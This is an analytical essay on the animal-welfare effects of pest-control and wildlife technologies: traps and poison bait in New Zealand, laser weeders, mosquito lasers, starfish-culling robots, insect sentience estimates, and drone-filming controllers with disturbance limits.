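| Main costs | buying, placing and servicing each trap | bait, flights and monitoring |

In *An assessment of animal welfare impacts*, a panel of 15 people, including vets and rodent specialists, rated the harm from anticoagulants and cholecalciferol as severe to extreme and lasting for days. The panel rated the harm from snap traps as anywhere from none to extreme, but lasting only seconds to minutes.

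Even a trap that wounds some animals compares well with poison bait. Suppose bait makes each animal suffer for three days, while a trap kills 84% almost at once and wounds the other 16%. The trap causes more total suffering only if each wounded animal suffers as badly for more than 450 hours (72 ÷ 0.16), or nearly 19 days.

The case for bait is that it can be used where trapping is impractical. The NZ Herald reports that Bay Bush Action used more than 500 AT220 traps to bring rats and possums close to undetectable levels over 260 hectares of Northland forest. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) announces $14.1 million for trapping and aerial drops of 1080 over 367,000 hectares, or about $38 per hectare. Trapping that area as densely as the Northland forest would take around 700,000 traps. In remote mountains, the practical alternative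 to aerial poisoning is therefore often to leave the predators alone. The cost per hectare of bait pods won't be known until people use them routinely.

The choice of poison affects a rat's welfare far more than whether a drone or a helicopter drops it. 1080 usually kills within hours, so replacing it with an anticoagulant would probably be worse for rats. Drones could help other animals by placing bait more precisely. However, the department sometimes relies on stoats and cats dying after they eat poisoned rodents, and precise placement can't control which animal finds a carcass. Norbormide, a rat-specific poison now awaiting registration in paste form, might reduce the danger to animals that eat poisoned carcasses.

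### Killing once instead of every year

The strongest welfare argument for eradication is that it would end what the strategy calls the "never-ending cycle of predator suppression". Rats breed quickly, so people who only reduce their numbers have to keep killing them.

In a hypothetical forest with 10,000 rats, killing 9,000 of them every three years would mean 72,000 deaths over 24 years if the population recovered each time. Eradicating the rats and then killing 50 invaders a year would mean 11,200 deaths over the same period. If both programmes use the same killing method, eradication is much kinder.

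The killing method can reverse this result. If suppression uses traps that take three minutes and eradication uses bait that takes three days, rats spend a total of about 3,600 hours dying under suppression and 806,400 under eradication. Eradication then causes over 200 times as much suffering, despite killing far fewer animals. Fewer deaths are therefore a good reason to prefer eradication, but not enough to justify slow poison where a faster method would work.

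The argument also depends on predators staying away. The Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026) reports that workers on the Russell Peninsula are removing some traps because there is nothing left to catch. The project has cleared rats from about 1,000 hectares and possums from 2,000, though rats still occasionally arrive by boat or swim across. RNZ's *'Reinvasion is inevitable'* (2025) describes a less lasting result near Wellington, where monitoring found no possums in one area after a 1080 drop. The regional council expects them to return and repeats the drops every five years.

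Removing the last predators is also difficult. On Bluff Hill, where few remain, BHMET recorded more than 25 encounters with a trap for every kill. If funding runs out before the last animals are gone, the programme will have killed animals without ending the need for more killing. Mice may also become targets, since removing rats and stoats could allow mouse numbers to grow.

SPCA New Zealand, an animal welfare charity, supports protecting native wildlife but wants funding to prioritise more humane ways of killing the targeted animals. It says that unnecessary suffering is unacceptable "even in pest control". A stricter critic could add that a rat poisoned today gains nothing from the deaths that eradication prevents later. Conservationists can reasonably answer that native animals also die painfully when predators are left alone. That is a reason to kill predators, but it doesn't justify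 killing them slowly, and the government could do what the charity asks without giving up its 2050 goal. It could start by making the trap test compulsory and requiring makers to report how many animals escape injured.

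## Machines that kill weeds, insects and starfish

New Zealand tests how quickly a trap makes a rat unconscious, but there seems to be no equivalent test for machines that kill insects or starfish. The designers of these machines usually give the animals' welfare no weight, much as with the lice on farmed salmon. Some of the machines are meant to kill animals, but laser weeders do so only by accident, since they target plants, which hardly anyone thinks can suffer.

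### Burning a weed at its growing point

A laser weeder moves along the crop rows while a camera films the ground. A neural network distinguishes weeds from the crop. Mirrors or a small robot arm then direct the beam at each weed's meristem, the growing point that produces new leaves, and the heat kills the seedling.

A laser weeder needs to locate a seedling's stem, because the centre of a box drawn around the plant may miss it. *Towards Efficient and Intelligent Laser Weeding* (2025) describes a network that detects both the plant and its stem. This improved weeding accuracy by 6.7% and cut energy use by 32.3% compared with earlier detection methods.

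The dose is the energy that reaches each square millimetre:

dose = laser power × time ÷ area of the beam

About 10 joules of laser energy per square millimetre usually kills a seedling with two true leaves. A 50-watt laser with a beam 2 mm wide, which covers 3.14 mm², delivers that dose in 0.63 seconds.

The safety rules are mostly meant to prevent fires and protect people. *TS-MAMP* (2026) describes a robot whose laser stays off if the robot has been nearly stationary for too long or if the software detects no valid target. These rules reduce the risk of overheating and stray shots, but neither would keep the laser off if a beetle were sitting on the weed.

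### What the beam does to beetles and worms

In *Side-effects of laser weeding* (2023), Andreasen, Vlassi and colleagues tested a 50-watt weeding laser on mealworm beetles and two-spot ladybirds. They aimed at the middle of each insect's back and counted deaths over the next 15 days.

| Dose (J/mm²) | Mealworm pupae | Adult mealworm beetles | Adult ladybirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% died | few died | some died |
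| 0.016 | 10% died; a third grew deformed | no more deaths than with no laser | wing cases turned brown |
| 0.32 | 62% died | about 2.5% died | not given |
| 0.80 | about 85% died | more than half died | almost all died |
| 7.95 | all died | 92.5% died | all died at once |

A dose of 0.80 is less than a tenth of what kills a weed, so an insect in the beam is unlikely to survive. Some insects that survived lower doses as larvae became deformed beetles and died soon afterwards. *Corrigendum* (Andreasen, Vlassi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the doses first published were about ten times too high, so anyone who quotes the experiment should use the corrected figures.

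Soil animals fared much better. The researchers put potworms, small white relatives of earthworms, in tubes of soil and fired at the surface. Even at 23.9 joules per square millimetre, the worms were generally no more likely to die within a week than untreated ones. The one exception was a species that the team tested only once, and the paper is inconsistent about which dose caused the extra deaths.

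The number of insects that die depends on how often the beam hits one. With 150 weeds per square metre, a 2 mm beam covers about 0.05% of the ground (the paper gives 0.5%, which looks like another tenfold error). An insect is hit if the beam touches any part of it, so a round insect 5 mm across at a random spot has a higher chance of being hit, about 0.6%. Insects that live on weeds face a much higher risk.

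Tillage and herbicides affect far more of the field than lasers do. *Laser weeding*, a study of couch grass, explains that tillage harms worms near the surface as well as spiders, ladybirds and parasitic wasps. Herbicides spread over most of the field and may linger in the soil. A laser weeder is therefore probably the least harmful of the three to insects, even if its objective ignores them, because it is precise. The advantage is smaller for couch grass and other perennials, which regrow from underground. Killing them by laser alone would take too much energy, so the study recommends also cutting up the underground parts mechanically. Removing every weed with a laser also removes any food and shelter the weeds provided.

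Andreasen and colleagues propose protecting some animals. A parallel beam that bounces off a stone could blind a dog or a hare, so they recommend a focused beam, which spreads out beyond the target. They also suggest that software could recognise ladybirds and spare them while killing pests. The software would spare ladybirds because they eat aphids, so it would not protect a beetle that ate the crop, even if the beetle were equally sentient.

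### Lasers that shoot flying insects

The best-documented insect-killing laser is the Photonic Fence, which American engineers first devised to stop mosquitoes that carry malaria. The disease kills over 600,000 people a year, most of them young children.

*An optical system to detect, surveil, and kill flying insect vectors* (Patt, Makagon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with two towers 30 metres apart. Infrared lamps light the space between them, so any insect crossing it appears as a silhouette. Two cameras locate the insect and check its size and speed. If these fall within a set range, a faster camera and a moving mirror keep the insect in view while software compares its outline and flight with those of the target species. If they match, a laser fires a brief pulse. The laser shuts off if a person or large animal is in the way.

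An earlier version, described by the optics society Optica, identified insects by how fast they beat their wings. Wingbeat speed can also distinguish female mosquitoes, which bite, from males. The later trials used silhouettes instead.

Killing a mosquito takes very little light. In *Optical tracking and laser-induced mortality of insects during flight*, Keller, Norton and colleagues (2020) fired lasers at mosquitoes one at a time in clear boxes, using 40 for each dose. A 25-millisecond pulse of green or blue light disabled 90% of them at a dose of 1.6 joules per square centimetre. That is 0.016 joules per square millimetre, or about 1/600 of the dose for a weed. One near-infrared laser with the same beam width and pulse length needed eight times as much.

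Patt and colleagues then tested the full-size fence in a long screened enclosure. They released insects on one side and, an hour later, counted those they recovered on the other.

| Insects released | Recovered, laser off | Recovered, laser on |
|---|---|---|
| 350 yellow fever mosquitoes | 38.3% | 0.9% |
| 600 citrus psyllids per test | 18.7% | 3.7% and 2.3% in two tests |

The laser cut the number of mosquitoes getting across by about 98%. It was less effective against psyllids, tiny sap-sucking insects that spread a disease that kills citrus trees, because the engineers had designed it for targets the size of mosquitoes.

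The researchers also released ten male orchid bees, and all ten survived. Bees are larger than mosquitoes and often faster, so the software didn't classify them as targets. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a fence that killed one bee in ten on average would still spare all ten about 35% of the time. The team chose male orchid bees because they are common locally, close in size to honey bees and, since they don't sting, easy to handle. Nobody tried the fence on harmless midges the size of mosquitoes, which would have been a harder test.

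One result hints at what might happen to such midges. When the researchers removed part of the screening, the system detected more than 1,000 wild insects a minute at dusk. Adding 10,000 mosquitoes barely changed the count, yet insect numbers were markedly lower on nights when the laser was on. Patt and colleagues treat this as a sign that the laser can work when many insects are present. But if adding the mosquitoes barely raised the count, killing only them could hardly have lowered it much. Many of the dead were probably local insects, although differences in weather between nights may also have affected the counts.

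Fox Business' *Laser-wielding mosquito killer hits market promising to track and zap backyard pests* reports that the Chinese startup Photon Matrix now sells a mosquito-killing laser, at $988 for an indoor model and $1,088 for an outdoor one. The company says the device fires only at insects that match a mosquito's size and other characteristics, and that the laser disables their wings.

A mosquito without working wings may take a long time to die. Keller and colleagues followed international guidelines for testing insecticides and counted a mosquito as disabled if it was dead or dying 24 hours after the laser pulse. This measure does not distinguish a laser that kills at once from one that leaves an insect crippled for a day.

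### Robots built to inject starfish

An adult crown-of-thorns starfish can eat up to 10 square metres of coral a year, and a fifth recorded outbreak is now emerging on the northern Great Barrier Reef. Roboticists at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built two underwater robots to kill the starfish. The first, COTSbot, is 1.35 metres long and weighs about 30 kg. It recognises a starfish with its cameras and injects it with bile salts through a pneumatic arm. According to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, COTSbot carries two litres of poison, enough for 200 injections, and its builders meant it to work alongside divers. Its successor, RangerBot, is small enough for one person to launch.

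QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* claims 99.4% accuracy in detecting the starfish. That figure doesn't show how often the robots mistake other objects for starfish. Suppose a robot examines 1,000 objects, ten of which are starfish, and gets 0.6% of each kind wrong. It would inject about six other objects along with the ten starfish. In COTSbot's reef trials, people checked every identification before the robot could inject.

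The robots don't appear to be routinely used to kill starfish. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Synthesis & Impact Report 2021–2024* (2025) describes culling by divers as the control programme's only method, with five or six vessels and more than 100 trained crew. It presents robotics and AI as ways to find starfish and the scars they leave on coral. Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026), published on 2 December, still describes divers injecting starfish one by one. It reports that a chemical lure drew a wild starfish towards it, which might one day make starfish easier to collect.

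Culling starfish seems to help the coral. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority cites modelling in which control improved coral cover by 2040 on 85% of the reefs where it took place. These accounts barely mention the starfish's welfare. Until 2014, divers had to inject each starfish more than ten times. A new agent then reduced this to a single injection, which saved labour and, if starfish can feel anything, probably reduced their suffering.

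### Can an insect suffer?

The most basic kind of evidence about pain in insects is nociception, which means detecting damage and reacting to it. Fruit fly larvae have nerve cells that respond to harmful heat, and they roll away from a hot probe. But nociception doesn't require feeling, since a person's hand pulls back from a hot stove before they feel pain.

Trade-offs provide stronger evidence. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice of heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both kinds were equally sweet, but used them more often when the unheated ones held weaker sugar water. A fixed reflex would not have changed with the sugar, so the bees' brains must have weighed heat against sweetness. The same research group later touched bees on one antenna with a hot probe, and the bees groomed that antenna more than the other. Such wound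 tending suggests that an injury still matters to an animal after its first reaction.

Gibbons and colleagues also assessed the research on insects against eight criteria for pain that Jonathan Birch and others had developed for the British government. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six, as did cockroaches and termites. Other groups met fewer, often because nobody had done the relevant experiments. The review didn't cover aphids.

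None of this proves that insects feel anything. The invented fan controller at the start of this subject also made trade-offs without feeling anything. Severely injured insects carry on feeding, which is hard to reconcile with pain as people know it, and a result from adult bees may not apply to a beetle larva. Starfish are even harder to judge because they have no brain, only a ring of nerve around the mouth with cords running down the arms, and researchers have hardly tested them for pain.

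Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates other than humans, as well as cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs and prawns. It doesn't cover insects, starfish or salmon lice, although ministers can add other invertebrates. The act wouldn't stop anyone from killing insects even if it covered them. It sets up a committee that reports on whether government policy gives due regard to animals' welfare, and ministers have to reply.

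The act covers decapods but not flies, though the evidence that decapods can suffer is arguably no stronger. The act is therefore a poor guide for a designer who wants to know which animals might suffer.

### Small chances and large numbers

One way to handle such uncertainty is to estimate expected harm:

expected harm = number killed × probability of sentience × intensity relative to a vertebrate

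*Sustainable laser-based technology for insect pest control* proposes killing aphids with a laser on an average French sugar beet field of 17.6 hectares, with a plant every 25 cm in rows 50 cm apart. Such a field has about 1.4 million plants (the paper's figure of 13.6 million looks ten times too high). If 5% of the plants need treatment and each has 100 aphids, the laser kills about 7 million aphids.

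Suppose there is a 1% chance that aphids are sentient, and that, if they are, an aphid's death is 1% as bad as a vertebrate's. Both figures are invented. The expected harm is then

7,040,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 704

or as much as killing 704 vertebrates. In the most successful Felixer trial, the number of feral cats fell by about 31. By this estimate, clearing one beet field of aphids does over 20 times as much expected harm, even though nobody doubts that cats can suffer and the aphids probably can't. The two would be equal only if the probability multiplied by the intensity were about 4 in a million.

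The result changes enormously with the assumptions.

| Probability of sentience | Relative intensity | Expected harm (vertebrate deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 1% | 1% | 704 |
| 10% | 10% | 70,400 |

The comparison also depends on how long each death takes, which the simple formula includes in "intensity". Suppose each cat suffers for 2 hours, or 62 hours in total, and the 1% figure describes only how bad each moment is for an aphid. If the laser kills every aphid within a second, the aphids' expected suffering equals about 12 minutes of a vertebrate's, but if each aphid takes a day to die, it equals nearly 17,000 hours. The speed of the kill can therefore matter more than whether the chance of sentience is 1% or 10%, and it is the one factor an engineer can measure and improve.

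### Zero is also a guess

Critics object that multiplying one guess by another gives a number that only looks precise. The method can also support almost any conclusion. Soil may hold more than 100,000 potworms per square metre, which would mean over 17 billion in the same beet field. If ploughing killed them all, and each counted for one ten-millionth of a vertebrate, the ploughing would outweigh the cats more than fifty times over. Many people would sooner distrust the arithmetic than accept that conclusion, and they have a point, because a result that depends entirely on a probability too small for anyone to estimate shouldn't decide much on its own.

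But leaving the animals out is also a guess. A weight of zero implies that they certainly can't suffer, or that their suffering wouldn't matter if they did. For mosquitoes and flies, which meet most of the criteria for pain, that is a stronger claim than putting the probability that they suffer at 1%. A weight of zero is easier to defend for starfish, though mostly because so few people have looked for evidence that they feel pain.

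Many practical choices don't depend on uncertain estimates of the probability that insects are sentient. If a spray takes six hours to kill the same aphids that a laser would kill in one hour, the spray causes six times as much expected suffering at any probability above zero. The probability does matter when people decide whether to kill the insects at all, or how much to pay to spare them. Even then, the human lives at stake would justify killing malaria mosquitoes on almost any plausible estimate.

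A maker could therefore take some easy steps without settling what insects feel. It could test the laser on harmless insects the same size as the target, and choose a pulse that kills outright over one that cripples. It could also report how long the insects take to die. The system that Keller and colleagues tested already tracked each mosquito for up to half a second after the pulse, so measuring the quickest deaths might need little more than a software change.

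## Drones that film and count wild animals

People who fly drones to study or film wildlife usually want to avoid disturbing the animals, whereas drones that drop bait in New Zealand are meant to kill. They don't always succeed, because the most detailed pictures are taken from close by, and a small drone that sounds like a swarm of bees can frighten an animal.

Counting animals from a drone conflicts less with their welfare than filming them does. Kline, Stevens and colleagues (2025) explain in *MMLA* that a population survey can use pictures taken from high up, in which an animal may be no more than 16 pixels across. Studying behaviour or recognising individuals takes about 100 to 300 pixels. With a fixed lens, an animal that is 100 pixels across at 20 metres is only 25 pixels across at 80 metres, so researchers who want to see what a zebra is doing have a strong reason to fly closer.

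### How close is too close

*Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife* (Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that animals' reactions depend mainly on a drone's height, distance, speed and noise. The distances at which they react vary greatly between species, and even between seasons for the same species.

| Animal | Reaction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo penguins | changed their behaviour | 30 m above |
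| Adélie penguins | changed their behaviour | 50 m above |
| Two species of swift | over 60% temporarily left their breeding sites | within 40 m |
| Harbour seals | responded to the drone | 80 m before breeding, 150 m while moulting |
| Asian elephants | became disturbed | 109 m above, on average |

For large land mammals, the review recommends flying drones 35 to 80 metres up, at less than 5 metres per second, and not directly over the animals. The long-term effects of repeated flights are poorly known, according to the review.

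The best evidence on giraffes comes from *Terrestrial mammalian wildlife responses to Unmanned Aerial Systems approaches* (2019), for which Bennitt, Bartlam-Brooks and colleagues flew drones towards seven herbivore species 223 times in Botswana. When a drone approached horizontally, giraffes became alert at about 100 metres and moved away at about 40 to 50. Wildebeest became alert at about 150 metres and impala at about 60.

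*Ungulate responses and habituation to unmanned aerial vehicles in Africa's savanna* (van Vuuren, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2023) reports more reassuring results from Namibia, based on 346 drone passes at heights of 15 to 55 metres over giraffes, zebras, oryx and other hoofed animals. The animals showed no reaction to 47% of passes, became alert on 33% and moved away on 19%. When a quiet drone first flew over at more than 50 metres, the chance that they would move was below 6%, and reactions became less likely with each further pass. The model of drone matters too, since at 50 metres one in the study produced about 46 decibels and another 65.

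An animal that doesn't flee from a drone may still be frightened. In a 2015 study, researchers in Minnesota flew drones over four wild black bears that carried heart monitors. The Wildlife Society reports that the bears reacted visibly to only two of the 18 flights, but their heart rates rose every time. In the most extreme case, a bear's heart rate rose from 41 to 162 beats per minute. Pleasant excitement can also raise the heart rate, but alarm seems much more likely when a noisy machine appears overhead. Four bears is a very small sample. However, MPR News' *Minnesota bear research finds drones, wildlife may not fly* (2015) points out that these bears already lived with the noise of farm equipment and traffic, so bears in a remote forest might react more strongly.

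Bears can get used to drones. Ditmer, Werden and colleagues (2019), in *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus*, flew a drone 15 metres above five captive bears, five times a day, two days a week. At first the bears' heart rates rose sharply, but by the third week the average rise on the day's first flight was below 10 beats per minute. The bears were still calm when flights resumed after a 118-day break. But they were already used to people and lawnmowers, so wild bears might take longer. The researchers also warn that a bear that learns to ignore mechanical noises may become less wary of real dangers.

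Flying two drones at once may disturb animals much more than flying one. Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues (2026), in *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise*, made 13 flights over groups of zebras in Kenya and scored each group's reaction from 0 (undisturbed) to 5 (panicked flight). Eight flights with one drone averaged about 1.3, and five flights with two drones averaged 3.9. The study covered only four groups, and the flights with two drones lasted twice as long, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

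### How CineWild weighs a giraffe against a shot

Most guidelines on disturbance are written for the pilot. *CineWild* (Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues, 2025) instead builds them into the software that flies the drone. Its controller, which the team revised in 2026, is one of the few animal-related systems with openly stated welfare weights and hard limits.

CineWild recalculates its plan every 0.4 seconds. It predicts where the drone and the animal will be over the next two seconds, then chooses the drone's acceleration, the camera's rotation and the zoom that give the lowest total cost:

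minimise film costs + distance cost + view cost + motion cost, subject to the no-fly zones

The film costs rise when the animal is in the wrong part of the picture or the camera films it from the wrong side. The other three costs stand in for the animal's welfare:

- The distance cost rises as the drone comes within the range at which its noise may disturb the animal.
- The view cost applies when the drone is close to the animal and in front of it, just outside its field of view.
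- The motion cost is twice the square of the drone's acceleration, because sudden manoeuvres make more noise.

The two no-fly zones are hard limits. The drone may not come within 5 metres of the animal or enter the animal's field of view when closer than 12 metres.

For a giraffe, the designers set the disturbance distance at 20 metres. The distance cost is then

15 × [*w*ₐ꜀ × (distance − 20)² + 1] between 5 and 20 metres

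15 × e^(−0.5 × (distance − 20)) at 20 metres or more

where *w*ₐ꜀ determines how steeply the cost rises as the drone gets closer. If *w*ₐ꜀ is 1, for illustration, a drone 15 metres from the giraffe has a cost of 15 × (25 + 1) = 390.

| Distance from giraffe | Distance cost |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,515 |
| 15 m | 390 |
| 20 m | 15 |
| 25 m | 1.2 |
| 30 m | 0.1 |

These numbers need to be compared with the penalty for a worse film. In the giraffe experiment, the penalty for filming from the wrong angle is about 707 × sin(error ÷ 2). Moving in from 20 to 15 metres adds a penalty of 375, the same as an angle error of 64°. With this weight, the controller would therefore film from a very poor angle before moving 5 metres closer.

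The exact weight mattered little. When Pueyo and colleagues varied the multiplier of 15 between 5 and 45, the share of time the drone spent within 20 metres changed by less than two percentage points. This is probably because a zoom lens removes most of the conflict by letting the drone back away while keeping the giraffe the same size in the picture.

The disturbance distance mattered much more. When the designers set it at 10, 20 or 30 metres, the drone retreated to that distance and stayed beyond it. A giraffe's protection therefore depends mainly on who chooses the distance and what evidence they use.

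### Why a drone hovers at the edge of a limit

Pueyo and colleagues compared CineWild with two other controllers in a simulator. One was an ordinary filming controller with no welfare costs. The other had the same film costs and a hard limit of 20 metres, but no other protection for the animal. They ran each controller ten times, starting the drone 13 to 15 metres behind a walking giraffe. The drone had to film the giraffe from behind, from the side and then in close-up.

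| | CineWild | Ordinary controller | Hard limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within 20 m | 15% | 100% | 22% |
| Average distance | 23.5 m | 10.9 m | 19.8 m |
| Time within 1 m of the limit | 10% | – | 91% |
| Average error in camera angle | 27° | 11° | 27° |
| Horizontal framing error (pixels) | 17 | 18 | 40 |

CineWild's 15% was mostly time spent backing away at the start. It framed the giraffe about as well as the ordinary controller did, but took 53 seconds to come within 30° of the requested side view, compared with 19 seconds for the ordinary controller. A quarter-circle around the giraffe is about 31 metres long at a distance of 20 metres, compared with 14 metres at the ordinary controller's distance of about 9 metres.

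The controller with only a hard limit spent 91% of its time within a metre of that limit. Its objective doesn't reward staying further away, and a longer route would delay the next shot. The 3-hour limit on heat stress in the invented chicken shed likewise gives no reward for doing better than required. Optimisers often end up at the edge of a limit for this reason, as would a fish farm that removed lice only when its count was about to become illegal.

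Flying right at the distance limit is risky if the limit marks a real danger. If the drone misjudges its distance by a metre, or the giraffe takes a step towards it, the drone is too close. Designers can add a safety margin to the limit or keep applying a penalty beyond it. CineWild uses a continuing penalty, which falls from 15 at 20 metres to 1.2 at 25. This small incentive was enough to keep the drone a few metres further out for most of the flight.

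In the second experiment, the controllers filmed a stationary tiger from the front. CineWild still let the drone be within the tiger's assumed field of view, and closer than 12 metres, for 2.5% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary controller and 75% for the one with only a distance limit. The distance limit did not keep the drone out of sight because the shot was already farther away than the limit required. The paper also says that CineWild took about 8 seconds to leave the tiger's view, which would be nearer 9% of a 90-second flight.

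The hard limit on entering the tiger's field of view was almost entirely responsible for keeping the drone out of sight. Just outside that field, the penalty for being near the tiger's view is at most about 0.5, while changing the camera angle by a single degree can add a penalty of about 2.5. The view penalty therefore did little to push the drone further out of sight. While the drone was close to the tiger, it stayed on average about 25° from the direction of the animal's gaze, and the assumed field of view ended at about 19°.

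The view cost and the limit on entering the tiger's view also apply only within 12 metres. A drone in front of the tiger breaks a hard limit at 11.9 metres but has no view cost at 12.1 metres, a difference the tiger would hardly notice. Pueyo and colleagues acknowledge that "the optimizer may exploit this boundary" and suggest phasing the cost out gradually. In the last part of the experiment, they asked for a frontal shot from 15 metres, and the drone flew into full view of the tiger to take it, but the 2.5% figure doesn't include that time.

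### Distances that suit the simulator

The 20-metre disturbance distance is much too short for many real giraffes, which became alert at about 100 metres in Botswana. CineWild's average distance of 23.5 metres and the ordinary controller's average are both well within that range. The simulation shows that the software can keep to a set distance, but not that a giraffe would be calm at that distance.

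Pueyo and colleagues call their distances illustrative and say they made them smaller than the field distances to fit the simulated scenes. The drones in Botswana were older models that flew straight at the animals, so a quiet drone that approached gently might get closer without alarming them.

A user could set CineWild's minimum distance from the animals to 100 metres instead of 20, but this would make filming harder. The average focal length was 71 mm at 23.5 metres, so the same framing from 100 metres would need a lens of about 300 mm, and the close-up would need roughly twice that. The drone's quarter-circle flight to a side view would lengthen to 157 metres. Zoom nearly removed the conflict between animal welfare and filming at 20 metres, but the conflict would return at 100 metres.

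The tiger's numbers are even less realistic. The designers gave it a field of view of 37.5°, but a real tiger's exceeds 180°. A real tiger could see a drone 25° to one side of its gaze. With a realistic field of view, the drone would have to stay at least 90° to the side, so no frontal shot would be possible within 12 metres. CineWild can't represent such an animal yet because it models the eye as a simple camera, which only works for views narrower than 180°.

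The designers also set the tiger's disturbance distance at 8 metres, deliberately below their desired filming distance of 10 metres. This let them test the visibility rules separately, which is reasonable in an experiment. In the field, it would mean choosing the shot first and then defining disturbance to exclude it. A film crew under pressure might be tempted to do this, and the controller would still record every limit as met.

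When the simulated tiger suddenly turned to face the drone, the no-fly zone moved with its gaze, leaving the drone controlled by CineWild inside it. For most of the time that followed, no plan satisfied the limits, so a backup rule moved the drone left until one did, which took 11 seconds on average. CineWild still did better than the other two controllers, which kept the drone in the tiger's view, but a real tiger that had just noticed a drone might react badly to seeing it fly sideways for that long.

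Nobody has yet tested CineWild on a live animal. In the physical trials, a person flew the drone around a lion puppet while the software controlled the zoom. The researchers switched off the no-fly zone for the lion's view because the room was too small. They plan field trials in which they would set the distances based on how each species responds.

### An alarm that counts raised heads

CineWild protects a giraffe by using distances chosen in advance, without checking whether the animal is calm. It would carry on filming from 21 metres even if the giraffe were staring at the drone. The system described in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) instead monitors the animals for signs of alarm.

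Zebras and other prey animals regularly look up to check for predators. As a drone approaches, more of them may raise their heads, and eventually the whole herd may run. A pilot who is busy flying can't watch every animal, so the software does it. It finds each animal in the video, classifies its behaviour and calculates a score:

herd score = animals with heads up ÷ animals detected

If the score stays above the alarm threshold for three frames in a row, a red warning appears and a chime sounds. The operator then decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on.

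The operator also sets the threshold, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Kline and colleagues suggest about 0.5 for herds that are used to people and 0.2 for those that aren't, and they used 0.3 in their tests. In a herd of nine, a threshold of 0.2 sounds the alarm when two animals have their heads up, 0.3 when three do, and 0.5 when five do.

There are good reasons to let an expert adjust the alarm threshold. For instance, mothers with young look up more often than other animals, as do animals recently disturbed by something else. But, as with lameness cameras, the person who would lose time by responding to an alarm also decides how easily it sounds. Someone who needs ten more minutes of footage can move the slider to 0.7, and the alarm won't sound until most of the herd is staring at the drone.

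A low threshold can cause false alarms in small herds. With four zebras and a threshold of 0.2, one animal looking up triggers the alarm, even if it is only making a routine check. Requiring three frames in a row doesn't help much, because at 30 frames a second they last only a tenth of a second. The classifier is also unreliable, with a reported accuracy of 70% for raised heads.

### What old footage can't show

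Kline and colleagues tested the system on recordings of seven earlier missions, all flown at heights of 15 to 25 metres.

| Mission | Place | Animals filmed | Flown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mpala, Kenya | 4 zebras, including a foal | a pilot |
| 2 | Mpala, Kenya | 8 giraffes | a pilot |
| 3 | Mpala, Kenya | 5 plains zebras | a pilot |
| 4 | The Wilds, Ohio | 5 Grevy's zebras | software, with a supervisor |
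| 5 | The Wilds, Ohio | 2 giraffes | software, with a supervisor |
| 6 | The Wilds, Ohio | 8 Przewalski's horses | software, with a supervisor |
| 7 | Ol Pejeta, Kenya | 9 plains zebras | software, with a supervisor |

Animals fled in four of the seven missions. In those four, the score first passed the threshold 53, 22, 38 and 91 seconds before the animals ran, an average of 51 seconds. Even with the shortest warning, an operator who took 5 seconds to respond would have had 17 seconds left, enough for a drone flying at 5 metres per second to retreat 85 metres.

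The researchers then simulated an operator who paused or retreated for 5 seconds whenever the alarm sounded. They estimated that this would cut disturbed behaviour by 93%, from 14 seconds per mission in the missions flown by a pilot to one second.

This figure can't show that the alarm would prevent disturbance, because the animals in the recordings were reacting to the drone that flew over them. If it had backed away, they might have gone back to grazing, or they might still have run. The recordings can't show which, so the simulation has to assume an answer. Kline and colleagues acknowledge this and call for field trials in which the operator responds to live warnings.

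The recordings also can't show that the drone was the cause each time animals fled. The first herd was leaving a watering hole when the pilot filmed it, and zebras run from many things. Kline and colleagues also don't report how often the alarm would have sounded in the three missions where no animal fled. A system that gave a warning every time before animals fled would be much less impressive if it also gave one every few minutes when herds were calm.

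The 93% cut also comes from comparing very different missions. The pilot's flights were all at one site in Kenya and averaged about 12 minutes. The automated flights averaged just over 4 minutes, and three of the four were at a conservation centre in Ohio. Animals at the centre may be more used to people and machines, and a shorter flight leaves less time for anything to go wrong.

The automated flights had already done nearly as well without the alarm. They averaged 2 seconds of disturbed behaviour according to the paper's results table, or 0.3 seconds according to its text. Using the table's figure, the alarm halves the disturbance to one second, but using the text's figure, it increases the disturbance slightly. Most of the 93% therefore reflects the difference between the two sets of missions. The totals are also inconsistent, since animals ran for 97 seconds in the four missions where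 they fled, but the averages imply only about 50 seconds of disturbance across all seven.

The study's measure of data quality counts a video frame as usable if the animals are visible and the herd score is below the threshold. A system that interrupts filming whenever the score is high will do well on this measure almost by definition. In a fairer test, biologists who didn't know which system had produced the footage would judge how much of it they could use.

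Field trials could answer most of these questions. Researchers could fly the same kind of drone over similar herds, choose at random whether the operator hears the alarm, and count how many herds run. They would need far more than seven flights, because the Kenyan and Namibian studies found that reactions vary with species, the mix of animals in the herd and how often drones have already passed over.

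### When calm animals make better pictures

Both systems protect animals partly because frightened animals yield worse data. A drone filming a giraffe as it browses loses the shot if the giraffe walks away. Kline and colleagues consider a mission failed once the herd runs, both because the animals are stressed and because their behaviour is no longer natural. Researchers first paid close attention to disturbance from aircraft when they realised that fleeing animals also made counts less accurate.

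Some of the welfare protection that these drones provide is therefore a by-product of wanting good footage or data, and it covers only disturbance that would spoil the result. For example, the Minnesota bears didn't visibly react on 16 of the 18 flights, so a camera would have recorded apparently normal behaviour while their hearts raced. An alarm triggered by changes in posture probably wouldn't have sounded on most of those flights. A researcher studying how bears move would have lost no data, and so would have had no reason to fly higher.

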